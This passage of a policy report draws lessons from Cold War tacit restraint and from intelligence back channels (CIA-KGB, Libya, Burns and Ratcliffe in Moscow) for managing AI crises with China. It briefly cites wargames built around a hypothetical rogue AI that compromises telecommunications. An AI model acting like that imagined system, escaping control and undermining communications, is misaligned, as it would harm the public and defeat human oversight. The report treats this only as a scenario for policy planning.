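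All four groups said it would help to have a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, set up in advance so that both sides were already familiar with the danger. Players in one run also wanted a secure means of communication, because they thought an AI like the one in the story would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications. The players asked for the back channel in the second half, when they knew China was not the attacker. It might have been more useful in the first half, while they were still weighing military options, but at that stage a Chinese denial would have been hard to believe without evidence. Better tools for tracing an attack, which the players also wanted, would make such a denial easier to check.

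Nobody in these games played China. The games show what some American officials and analysts think they would need, but they cannot show whether Beijing would answer a call or tell the truth. RAND invited people from the intelligence community, but they sat in a room with their colleagues and a notetaker, and the game did not include dealing privately with an officer from a hostile service.

Another RAND game bears on whether the leader in a race would want to hold back. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in a second *Infinite Potential* report, summarise six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has already built such a system and asks for government support. Players who worried most about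 AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Those who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action. All the players had the same briefing, so they disagreed because of their beliefs about AI. A rival trying to predict American restraint would have to know which of these groups the president listened to.

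Games that include several governments give some idea of how the side that is behind might react. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one in which teams play countries such as the United States and China. Its developers found that governments that thought they were losing the race sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. This breakdown is more violent than a mismatch between X and Y, but both begin when players see that an outcome favours the other side.

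These results come from small groups, and a few forceful people can sway a two-hour discussion. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compares how experts and language models play a US-China crisis game, lists small samples and doubtful generality as long-standing problems with war games. Organisers have started to run more sessions, and a later *Infinite Potential* report by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) drew on ten exercises with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Others have recruited more senior players. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of cabinet ministers in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. The attackers in that scenario were criminals misusing an AI model, so it tested how a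 government handles an AI crisis more than how it deals with a rival.

More sessions and more senior players would still not show whether a back channel changes what governments do. To test that, researchers would need to put opposing teams through the same crisis and give a channel to only some of them, chosen at random. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used random assignment to study a related question. Experienced players faced rivals with different levels of AI capability, and the difference had no observable effect on the strategies they chose.

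## Case histories: nuclear restraint and reassurance with nothing written

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes restrained themselves or reassured each other without signing anything. Few of these episodes were purely tacit, because someone usually sent a message or made a speech. Their tolerance of each other's spy satellites came closest to being purely tacit, and it also lasted the longest of these cases.

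### Letting a rival watch from orbit

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused. According to *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023), Moscow had less to gain because the KGB could already get inside American institutions. Washington knew so little that its newest maps of some Soviet regions dated from tsarist times. It launched 516 balloons to photograph Soviet territory, but only 34 brought back useful pictures.

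Two years later the first satellite, Sputnik, crossed the United States several times without American permission, which made it awkward for Moscow to argue that satellites needed permission to fly over other countries. At the Paris summit of 1960, Khrushchev demanded an apology for the U-2, an American spy plane that Soviet forces had just shot down. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, pointed out that Soviet satellites were passing over France. Khrushchev replied that he objected only to craft with a man in them, and Eisenhower wrote "most interesting" in his notes, as War on the Rocks recounts.

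Khrushchev's remark was not a promise. Soviet diplomats later proposed a ban on reconnaissance satellites at the United Nations, according to the CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*. A Soviet commentary of January 1963, which appears in a list released by the US spy satellite agency, the NRO (2017), called the American Samos satellites a system of "space espionage". In the autumn of 1963 Moscow dropped its demand for a ban, and the outer space principles the UN adopted that December did not include one. The complaints lasted longer than the demand. *Surveillance from Space* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1963) still described them as bitter in October. But by then the Soviet Union had been flying its own photographic satellites for more than a year, and a ban would have applied to those too.

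Both sides gained from watching, and in some ways from being watched. In the 1950s American analysts overestimated the Soviet bomber force, and some commanders wanted to attack before it grew larger. Satellite photographs weakened their case. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Khrushchev lost a useful bluff, but Washington also had less reason to strike first or to build against a force that did not exist. Muszyński-Sulima argues that states cannot know each other's intentions and so judge each other by capabilities, which makes ignorance dangerous. But photographs can also be dangerous because they show an attacker where to aim, so being watched reassures a government only if its forces could survive an attack by the watcher.

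In 1963 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could easily have destroyed the other's satellites, so each may have tolerated them only because it was unable to stop them. By the end of the 1960s both had tested weapons that could destroy satellites, so the fact that neither attacked is better evidence of restraint.

The two governments put this tolerance in writing in the 1972 SALT agreements, which limited missiles and missile defences. Each side would check the other's compliance using its own "national technical means", a phrase that The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes as a euphemism for spy satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means and not to deliberately hide weapons from them. The promise about hiding weapons went beyond their tacit practice, since a state can leave a satellite alone and still hide weapons from it. The United States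 did not publicly admit that it took photographs from space until 1978.

### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each announced in 1958 that they would suspend nuclear tests while their diplomats negotiated a treaty in Geneva. No inspectors checked that they complied. "No tests" was as simple a limit as Schelling's "no gas", but it was still slightly ambiguous. Scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out experiments with nuclear yields smaller than a pound of TNT, which the US government did not count as tests.

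On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a weapon two days later. On 3 September the United States and Britain proposed an immediate halt. The Soviet negotiator answered the next day by reading out the 30 August statement, according to a record in a document archive run by the human-rights group ICAAD. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. In October the Soviet Union fired two shots that American officials estimated at 30 and 50 megatons, according to a chronology in the same archive.

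Schelling had expected the threat of matching tests to hold such a moratorium together. The United States did match the Soviet tests, but the threat had not deterred Moscow. An American intelligence assessment from that week, the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7*, gave growing weight to the technical and military needs that Soviet commanders were pressing on Khrushchev. Moscow also complained about France, an American ally that had begun testing in 1960 and had never joined the moratorium.

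The same estimate left open the possibility that the Soviet Union had tested in secret during the moratorium. In the end, Moscow resumed testing openly, but Washington had missed the preparations. Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", as quoted in Realtime 1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. The United States conducted a small underground test within two weeks, but did not begin its own atmospheric series in the Pacific until the following April. A government that prepares quietly can therefore gain months on a rival that keeps to the spirit of the limit. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed returning to what a summary in the Office of the Historian's *October 1961* calls an "uncontrolled moratorium".

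The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 put in writing only the part of the moratorium that each side could check from outside. It left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections. According to an official history held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), Moscow withdrew an earlier offer of two or three inspections after the signing and maintained that each country's own seismic instruments were enough. Both sides then routinely tested underground, and the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty made it easier for them to keep developing weapons. The treaty did add one protection that the moratorium had lacked by requiring three months' notice to withdraw, compared with the two days Washington had in 1961.

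### The parallel cuts of 1964

In January 1964 President Johnson offered to close plants that made material for nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union did the same, "plant by plant, with inspection on both sides". The arrangement that followed involved no inspection. On 20 April Johnson announced cuts that would eventually lower American plutonium output by 20 percent and enriched uranium output by 40 percent. Khrushchev announced Soviet reductions at the same time, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

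Each leader presented the cuts as his own decision, but the two had arranged the announcements together. On 17 April Johnson sent a message through the Soviet ambassador asking whether his speech could refer to parallel Soviet action. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev remarked that Johnson had evidently written before reading an earlier Soviet reply on the same subject. The leaders needed several messages in a few days to agree on what to say, so they were not coordinating tacitly. The episode is closer to an informal understanding that each side announced in a public speech instead of signing.

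Neither side could check much of what the other had promised. Johnson promised percentage cuts from a secret level of production, and Khrushchev promised a substantial reduction in enriched uranium without giving a figure. Plants that extract plutonium release a gas, krypton-85, from which a rival can estimate their output. Enrichment leaves no such trace, and a photograph of an enrichment plant gives only a rough idea of its output.

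Both governments may have wanted to cut production anyway. Johnson had said in January that they had already produced explosive force equal to 10 tons of TNT for every person on earth. The United States stopped enriching uranium for weapons later in 1964 and never resumed. The Soviet Union, where Khrushchev fell from power that October, continued until the late 1980s. The parallel cuts may have been meant as a first step towards a written ban on producing such material, which American presidents had sought since Eisenhower, but they did not lead to one. *We can't go on the way we are* (National Security Archive, 2010) describes how the effort to get a ban kept failing.

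### Spies as a source of alarm and of calm

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss an enemy's preparations for nuclear war. The National Security Archive (2018) published his speech from Ukrainian KGB files. The KGB and its East German counterpart, the Stasi, began building a system to detect such preparations, called RYAN after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The signs they considered included full car parks at government offices, large blood drives, museums moving their treasures and the mass slaughter of livestock, according to Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. KGB stations had to report alarming information even if they doubted it, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for British intelligence. Moscow could therefore receive a stream of warnings that their senders did not believe.

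In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. Gordievsky later said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, and that the KGB feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that American eavesdroppers learned the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on an alert that "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for the US Air Force in Europe, decided not to raise the American alert in response, and the exercise ended without incident.

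Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded, after more than 75 interviews, that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", as quoted by the National Security Archive. Miles, who used the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, thinks the danger is a myth. Most accounts of the scare go back to Gordievsky, and nobody has found the telegram. The Soviet Politburo discussed only domestic business at its first meeting after the exercise. The Soviet alert also ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear strikes, according to Miles. Frightened commanders should have been most watchful then.

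Those who think the danger in 1983 was real reply that many Soviet records remain closed, and that a war can start without a decision at the top. An essay for the History News Network concedes that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch, but argues that the risk of war by miscalculation had risen. Perroots's account of the Soviet alert became public in 2021. In March of that year, Miles (2021) still rejected the idea of a near miss in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*. The State Department has since removed 15 pages about the episode, including Perroots's account, from its official history, according to the National Security Archive (2025).

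There is little evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack. There is more evidence that some Soviet forces were preparing for one, and that an American alert could have made matters worse. Two senior CIA officials who answered Perroots in 1989 wrote that another officer in the same position might have recommended such an alert, with "serious escalatory consequences". Perroots's restraint was not tacit coordination, since there is no sign that he was counting on the Soviet side to hold back in return.

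Spies and eavesdroppers may also have calmed the Soviet side. Rainer Rupp, who spied for East Germany at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war. The Berliner's *The spy who saved the world* credits this message with making Moscow call off an offensive, but that claim goes beyond the evidence, since Miles found no sign that Moscow was considering one. But the historian Nate Jones notes, in a letter reprinted by Unredacted, that Rupp also recalled hearing that "the Russians are really scared". Miles adds that the Soviet military listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed it would recognise a real order to fire.

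Such sources can be more convincing than a diplomat because the government they report on does not choose what they reveal. Schelling had made this point about ancient rulers who exchanged spies. For the same reason, a government cannot easily use them on purpose to reassure a rival. If NATO had known about Rupp and fed him comforting reports, his word would have been no better evidence than a press release. NATO's members did not want to keep him in place, and a German court later sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

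According to Miles, the National Security Council kept President Reagan, the vice president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of Able Archer to show that the exercise was only a rehearsal. Gordievsky's reports reached Reagan, but accounts of their effect conflict. Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended one. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, remembered Reagan thinking that Soviet fears were either paranoia, which should be ignored, or a pose, which should be ignored even more firmly. In 1989 the two governments agreed in writing to give each other advance notice of one major strategic exercise a year.

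### Telling a rival about locks

In June 1962 Kennedy decided to buy locking devices for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). These devices, called permissive action links, stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that officials feared an ally might seize a weapon, or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

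The rest of this account comes mostly from people's memories. Former American officials and scientists have recalled telling Soviet counterparts about the locks informally, sharing the idea but not the designs, in the hope that Moscow would do something similar. These recollections are weak evidence of influence, because Moscow already kept its warheads under tight central control, partly out of distrust of its own officers, and Soviet engineers could have thought of locks themselves.

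Even so, the reasoning behind the disclosure is sound. If a Soviet colonel could not fire a missile without permission, Americans were safer whether or not Moscow gave anything in return. There was no bargain to break, so Washington did not need to detect breaches or threaten to retaliate, which was the main difficulty in the other cases. A rival who knew exactly how a lock worked might learn to defeat it, but sharing only the idea kept that risk small.

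### What held and what did not

| Case | What the rival could observe | How long it lasted | Whether the two sides later wrote it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of spy satellites | Orbits, and any attack on a satellite | From about 1963 to the end of the Cold War | Yes, in 1972 |
| Test moratorium | Large explosions, but not preparations or every small underground test | Just under three years | In part, in 1963 |
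| Parallel production cuts | Some plutonium output, but little about enrichment | Uncertain on the Soviet side | No |
| Restraint during Able Archer | Alerts and radio traffic, sometimes misread | A few days | In part, through the 1989 rule on advance notice |
| Disclosure of weapon locks | Almost nothing inside the other side's weapons | No continuing limit to keep | No |

Of the five conditions that theory suggests, visibility is the biggest difference between the restraint on attacking satellites and the production cuts. It does not explain the end of the moratorium, which Moscow broke openly because it valued new tests more than American restraint. Unlike the other two limits, the restraint on attacking satellites also protected something each government used every day, because attacking the other's satellites would have put its own at risk.

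The two governments had also tolerated each other's reconnaissance satellites for nine years before they formally agreed to. They then used those satellites to verify missile limits that they had never managed to set tacitly. On nuclear testing, they turned to a treaty after unwritten restraint had failed.

A limit on training advanced AI models would resemble the production cuts more than the satellites, because a rival cannot easily see what a data centre's computers are doing. Spies might find out, as Rupp did at NATO, but they could also steal the model. Telling a rival how to keep an AI system from acting without authorisation is closer to sharing the locks, because the government that shares the idea can benefit even if it never learns whether the rival used it.

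## Case histories: direct contact between rival intelligence services

Rainer Rupp and Oleg Gordievsky influenced what rival governments believed, but the governments they spied on had not chosen to send a message through them. Rival intelligence services also talk to each other deliberately. Both sides often confirm these meetings later, so it is fairly easy to show that a message arrived. Showing that it changed what the other side did is much harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

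### The line between the CIA and the KGB

The Gavrilov channel between the CIA and the KGB grew out of occasional meetings that went back to at least 1976. Retired American officials, many of them unnamed, describe these meetings in The Moscow Times' *For 20 Years, CIA-KGB Talked Via Back Channels*. One said the services met when either side feared the other had strayed "out of bounds" in its secret work.

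The 1976 meeting in Vienna concerned the murder of Richard Welch, who ran the CIA's operations in Athens. Gunmen had killed him in December 1975. William Colby, the CIA's director, ordered his officers to meet the KGB and find out whether it had played any part. At the meeting, they made clear that the CIA would not tolerate such a killing. The senior KGB officer was angry, but one source said that the Soviet service "remembered the representation".

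The message arrived, but the KGB had not killed Welch, so there was no Soviet conduct to change. The Moscow Times attributes the murder to a Cypriot group, although the Greek group 17 November claimed it, which is a reason for some caution about the article's other details. If the meeting helped, it was probably by making the CIA less likely to take revenge on the wrong people. A Soviet denial was somewhat credible because the KGB had its own officers in capitals around the world, and revenge killings would have endangered them too.

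A rule against killing each other's officers is an obvious limit in Schelling's sense. Everyone can see that an officer is dead, but it is often unclear who was responsible, and the two services could meet privately to ask each other. Two governments would similarly need a way to ask each other about an AI incident of uncertain origin.

The next known meeting was about William Buckley, the CIA's station chief in Beirut, whom gunmen kidnapped in March 1984. William Casey, the CIA's director, ordered another session in Vienna to see whether the Soviets could help find out what had happened. A source told The Moscow Times that there was no evidence of Soviet involvement, but the article does not mention any Soviet help. Buckley died in captivity. Asking the KGB for help was a bigger request than asking it for a denial, because a useful answer might have exposed the KGB's sources in Lebanon.

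The KGB had complaints too. According to a retired CIA official, the Soviets had convinced themselves that the Americans were drugging and kidnapping their officers, and they suspected that the CIA had been too aggressive in Peru, where one of those officers had died. Like the two American complaints, these concerned how the services treated each other's people.

The Moscow Times mentions no meeting between 1976 and 1984, a period that includes the Able Archer exercise of November 1983. The services may have held meetings then that were never revealed. On the public record, they used their contact to discuss a murdered officer and a kidnapped one, but not whether either side was about to start a war.

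The tone had changed by December 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev came to Washington to see President Reagan. Robert Gates, the CIA's second-in-command, had dinner with Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign operations. During the visit, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles, but diplomats and arms-control officials had negotiated it.

The channel became more formal in 1989 under Milton Bearden, head of the CIA's Soviet division. The services set up a secure telephone line between their headquarters in Virginia and Moscow. In 1990 they discussed cooperating against Iraq and, according to one source, reducing their operations against each other. In July 1991 Bearden took a delegation to Moscow to discuss arms proliferation, chemical and biological weapons, and drugs. The two sides later cooperated publicly on terrorism and the spread of weapons,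 because the weakening Soviet state still had thousands of nuclear warheads.

The talks therefore took 15 years to move from Welch's murder to the spread of weapons. By then Gorbachev had let Eastern Europe go and the Cold War was ending, so better relations probably did more to widen the channel's agenda than the channel did to improve relations. The services also kept spying on each other. Throughout the later talks, the KGB was running Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had begun selling it the names of the agency's Soviet sources in 1985. The example supports using a service channel to contain quarrels between the services, but it gives much less reason to expect the same channel to limit a weapons race or stop either service from stealing secrets.

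### Who changed whose behaviour

The KGB may have got more out of the channel than the CIA did. On the eve of German unification in October 1990, Bearden met his Soviet counterpart in East Berlin and heard Soviet worries about KGB officers defecting to the West. His critics inside the CIA said he began to reduce the number of defectors the agency would support. One of the losses they cited was Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who had secretly copied files for years. The CIA turned him away, and he took his notes to the British.

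If the critics were right, a message did change what the other side did, and the CIA was worse off for it. But the evidence is weak. Mitrokhin approached the Americans in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, when the CIA had less need of Soviet defectors. He brought handwritten notes, which were easier to doubt than original documents. The CIA may still have wanted to avoid upsetting Moscow, and an agency that values a relationship has a reason to do that even when nobody asks it to.

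A similar American request failed. At another secret meeting, Gates asked Kryuchkov to release the wife and children of Gordievsky, whom British intelligence had smuggled out of Moscow in 1985. Kryuchkov had the authority to release them but did not. They got out only in September 1991, when the KGB had a new head and Kryuchkov was in prison for helping to lead an unsuccessful coup against Gorbachev.

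Kryuchkov's part in the coup shows another weakness of relying on spy chiefs for their access to the national leader. In the summer of 1991, the man the CIA knew best in Moscow was plotting to remove Gorbachev.

### Two misleading contacts in 1962

*Diplomatic Back Channels Were Once Seen as a Good Thing* (Usdin, 2018) describes two earlier contacts connected with the Cuban missile crisis, each between a Soviet intelligence officer and an American who was not an intelligence officer.

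Georgi Bolshakov, an officer of the GRU (Soviet military intelligence), worked in Washington under cover as a journalist and later as a press attaché. In 1951 he befriended Frank Holeman, a reporter for the New York Daily News. Vice President Richard Nixon encouraged the friendship because it gave him a way to reach the Kremlin. In 1958, when Moscow was trying to force the Western powers out of West Berlin, Holeman and another GRU officer relayed messages between Nixon and Khrushchev. Usdin credits these messages with helping to reduce the tension.

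In May 1961 Holeman introduced Bolshakov to Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general. The two met more than 40 times in 15 months. Kennedy took no notes and left most of the meetings off his official calendar. He and the president treated Bolshakov as a friend and dismissed FBI warnings that he was a professional intelligence officer.

In August 1962 President Kennedy told Bolshakov that he had ordered the US military to stop aerial inspections of Soviet ships bound for Cuba, as a gesture to reduce tension. Bolshakov flew to Russia the next day and told Khrushchev in person. He also brought the Kennedys assurances from Khrushchev that the arms going to Cuba were defensive. In October the Kennedys learned that the shipments included nuclear missiles, and Robert Kennedy later called the assurances "one gigantic fabric of lies".

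The messages had arrived intact in both directions, but the assurances were false. Bolshakov may not have known this, since Moscow had not told even its ambassador in Washington about the missiles. A sincere messenger can pass on false assurances if his own government has misled him, and a long friendship can make the deception more effective. Bolshakov's good record could have worked like the cheats' early cooperation in the Harvard experiment, whether or not Khrushchev planned it. The Kennedys learned of the missiles from U-2 photographs, not through the channel.

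The other contact began in 1961, when Alexander Feklisov, the KGB's top officer in Washington, invited John Scali, a reporter for ABC News, to occasional lunches, supposedly so that Feklisov could practise his English. The FBI asked Scali to accept and questioned him after each lunch.

On 26 October 1962, at the height of the crisis, Feklisov asked Scali to lunch again. Scali then told the State Department that Feklisov had suggested a deal in which the Soviet Union would dismantle its bases in Cuba under UN supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would promise not to invade. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote a favourable reply, cleared it with the president and gave it to Scali to pass on.

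Feklisov reported nearly the same conversation to Moscow, but wrote that Scali had proposed the deal. Decades later, Feklisov said that he had been fishing for information and had no message from Khrushchev to deliver. The Soviet ambassador did not want the KGB to bypass his negotiations and refused to let the report go to Khrushchev, so Feklisov sent it to KGB headquarters instead. By the time it reached the Kremlin, Khrushchev had already backed down, and there is no evidence that he read it.

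American officials were angry and confused when Khrushchev's messages did not mention the deal they thought he had offered. The contact had carried nothing from Khrushchev, and each side thought the other's man had made the proposal. Khrushchev eventually accepted a pledge not to invade Cuba, which made the lunch look like a success. The contact became public in 1964, and until 1989 scholars generally assumed that the Kremlin had used Feklisov as its messenger, according to Fursenko and Naftali (1995), in *Using KGB Documents*.

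Bolshakov had the authority to speak for Khrushchev but carried false assurances, while Feklisov had no such authority, though Washington assumed he did. Governments can largely prevent confusion over authority by naming their contacts in advance and agreeing how each will prove that he speaks for his leader, but these steps do not prevent deception. An American officer told by a Chinese counterpart that a dangerous AI system was under control might know exactly whom the counterpart represented and still need independent evidence.

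### Libya's offer and the CIA's disbelief

Libya is the strongest case in which contacts between intelligence officers preceded a real change in a government's conduct. Douglas London, who ran the CIA's operations in North Africa at the time, gives a first-hand account in Just Security.

In 2002 American and Libyan diplomats were secretly discussing the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, which had killed 270 people. The United States wanted Libya to accept responsibility and compensate the families. The Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, wanted an end to sanctions and feared that the United States might target his country after the attacks of September 2001. William Burns, then a senior State Department official, led the American side. While the diplomats met in a large group, London talked alone with Musa Kusa, head of Libya's external intelligence service.

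London kept Burns informed so that Qaddafi would hear the same terms from the diplomats and the spies. When the negotiations stalled just short of a deal, London told Kusa privately that Washington would make no further concessions. Kusa promised to advise Qaddafi accordingly, and the two governments then reached an agreement.

A diplomat could have made the same claim, but negotiators often call an offer final when it is not. London thinks the two men came to trust each other because both were careful to promise less than they delivered. His account makes it plausible that the private meeting helped, but he is describing his own success, and the account can't show that Qaddafi would otherwise have refused.

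London and Kusa kept meeting in several countries, mainly about terrorism. So few people knew of the talks that another American intelligence agency discovered them and prepared to report London as a possible security risk. As American forces got ready to invade Iraq in 2003, London read Kusa a warning from the White House that Libya would be either with the United States or against it.

Later, over drinks in a European city, Kusa invited London to visit Libya. London took this for politeness until Kusa explained that Qaddafi wanted to give up his nuclear programme and chemical weapons. Kusa asked for a team of technical experts and guaranteed them access to any site they wanted to see.

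London's superiors did not believe him, because they were certain Qaddafi would never admit to having such a programme, let alone surrender it. London writes that they accused him of inventing the offer to advance his career. When Kusa pressed for an answer, London could only tell him Washington was still considering it. Kusa then went to Britain with one of Qaddafi's sons and made the same offer to the British, who thought it genuine and told the CIA. Another CIA official took over the talks, and Libya publicly renounced the weapons in December 2003.

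The CIA received this message without trouble but did not believe it. Its disbelief seemed reasonable, because the agency had been working in secret to disrupt the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan's supply of nuclear technology to Libya and knew that Qaddafi was still trying to build a programme. An offer that contradicts what a service already believes may need to arrive by more than one route. If a Chinese officer offered to open a laboratory to American inspectors, his American counterpart would have to convince people in Washington who had spent years collecting evidence of Chinese concealment.

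The offer came through the channel, but sanctions and the fear of attack probably did more to produce it. Libya was also far weaker than the United States, which limits the comparison with China. Once weapons were at stake, the two sides had experts inspect the sites in Libya and remove equipment instead of relying on the understanding between London and Kusa.

Rebels overthrew and killed Qaddafi in 2011. London notes that some analysts think giving up his weapons had weakened him, and that rulers such as Vladimir Putin may have concluded they could lose everything by cooperating with the CIA. A successful deal through a quiet channel can therefore make later deals harder to reach.

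### Burns as messenger

After Burns became director of the CIA in 2021, President Biden sent him abroad with messages more often than earlier presidents had sent his predecessors. London argues that autocrats like dealing with the CIA because security services have great influence in their own systems, so they assume the CIA has similar influence in Washington.

| Place and date | What Burns wanted | What happened next |
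|---|---|---|
| Kabul, August 2021 | More time for American forces to leave, according to reports of a meeting with the Taliban's Abdul Ghani Baradar | The Taliban kept to the deadline |
| Moscow, November 2021 | To deter Russia from invading Ukraine | Russia invaded three months later |
| Ankara, November 2022 | To deter Russia from using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | Russia did not use one |
| Beijing, May 2023 | To restore contact after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon | Senior officials resumed meetings, and Biden met Xi Jinping in November |

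The Moscow trip is the clearest example of a message that arrived but did not work. Burns met Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, and spoke to Putin, who had stayed at his villa on the Black Sea. Il Foglio's *The CIA director spends four hours in Moscow* (2026) describes Burns waiting for Putin's call in an office near the Kremlin that contained only a telephone. It was clear who spoke for whom, and Burns could show that Washington knew about the invasion plan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The CIA Director's Not-So-Secret Trip to Moscow* calls the effort a failure. Putin evidently wanted the war more than he feared the consequences Burns described.

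After the Ankara meeting with Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, Russia's nuclear threats appeared to subside, as London observes and as Washington had wanted. But American officials had given similar warnings in public and through other contacts, and the leaders of China and India had spoken against nuclear use. Russia had also finished withdrawing its troops from the Ukrainian city of Kherson a few days before the meeting, without using a nuclear weapon to cover their retreat. Burns may have reinforced a decision Putin had already made. To show that the meeting did more, historians would need Russian records of Putin's intentions before and after Naryshkin reported back.

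The Beijing visit matters most for AI because it involved China. The two governments had largely stopped talking after the balloon incident in February 2023. London credits Burns with preparing the way for Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who met Xi in June. Jake Sullivan also helped reopen contact through long talks that May with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. Washington's goal was easier to achieve in Beijing than in Moscow. China could receive a visitor without abandoning a plan or giving up a weapon, and it had its own reasons to want a summit.

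### Ratcliffe's visit to Moscow

John Ratcliffe, who became CIA director under President Trump in 2025, stayed in contact with Naryshkin. In June of that year, Naryshkin said the two had agreed that they could call each other at any time. This is the simplest form of informal understanding, since it commits neither man to anything beyond perhaps taking the other's calls. The Spectator (2026) refers to regular calls between them. *Russian Foreign Intel Head Calls His Contacts With CIA Leadership Good* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Naryshkin described those contacts as good in September 2026.

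On 25 August 2026 Ratcliffe flew to Moscow. The Kremlin confirmed the next day that he had held talks with his Russian counterparts but had not met Putin (Associated Press, *The Kremlin says the CIA director held talks in Moscow*, 2026). Naryshkin called the meeting part of a "standard working format" (The Moscow Times, *Russian Spy Chief Says Meeting With CIA Director Was 'Nothing Special'*, 2026).

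Hürriyet Daily News' *CIA chief's Moscow trip puts NATO concerns in focus* sets out conflicting accounts of what Ratcliffe told the Russians. The Wall Street Journal and CBS News, citing people briefed on the trip, reported that he had warned Russia against attacking a NATO member. Trump denied there was any such warning, and the Kremlin dismissed the reports as "scare stories". According to a New York Times report, also published as The Irish Times' *CIA director gives bleak assessment of Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026), Ratcliffe gave a grim view of Russia's prospects to Alexander Bortnikov, head of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and urged the Russians to make a deal before their position worsened.

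The denials don't settle whether Ratcliffe gave a warning about NATO. If he did, a public denial could help Putin hold back without appearing to give in, which is the advantage of secrecy that Carson describes. It could also lead Putin to doubt that Trump stood behind the warning. If Russia had no plan to attack, the absence of an attack would not show that the warning worked. Hürriyet Daily News considered the available information too thin to conclude that Moscow had a specific plan to move against the Baltic states.

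In December, Ratcliffe told a security forum in California that he had gone to Moscow to give Putin "a clearer picture" of the war and of Russia's losses, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *CIA director says he traveled to Moscow to give Putin clearer picture* (2026). The article's summary says that he met Putin, which the Kremlin had denied. If the Kremlin's version is right, Ratcliffe's assessment reached Putin through Bortnikov and Naryshkin, whereas Burns had spoken to Putin by telephone. A leader whose advisers soften bad news may therefore have received the American assessment from those same advisers.

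The message had not brought peace by the time Ratcliffe said that Russia would not end the war that winter (PBS News, *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter*, 2026). A bleak forecast might still influence a later decision, but more than three months later there was no public sign that it had.

The trip was not very secret either. Flight trackers followed Ratcliffe's military transport plane from Maryland to Latvia and on to Moscow. Ukraine also knew, because Washington had asked it not to strike Moscow, St Petersburg and parts of northern Russia while the delegation was there, a senior Ukrainian official told the Associated Press. The publicity worried European governments and raised the suspicion that the message was partly for them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Making Sense of John Ratcliffe's Trip to Moscow* suggests that Ratcliffe's real audience may have been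 outside the Kremlin.

Telephone calls attract less attention and take minutes to arrange, which would matter more in an AI incident spreading by the hour. Kommersant's *Глава ЦРУ сообщил о контактах с российскими спецслужбами* (2026) reports that Ratcliffe told the California forum that the CIA had always had a line to the FSB and that he was still in touch with the Russian services. He also said that he did not trust the word of the leaders of America's main adversaries. He can still call them despite this distrust, but it limits how much he can do with an answer he cannot check.

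## Case histories: rules for warships that meet at sea

Ratcliffe had no easy way to check what the Russians told him. Naval officers have less of this problem because they can see and photograph how close another ship has come. That helped the American and Soviet navies agree on rules for meeting at sea in the middle of the Cold War.

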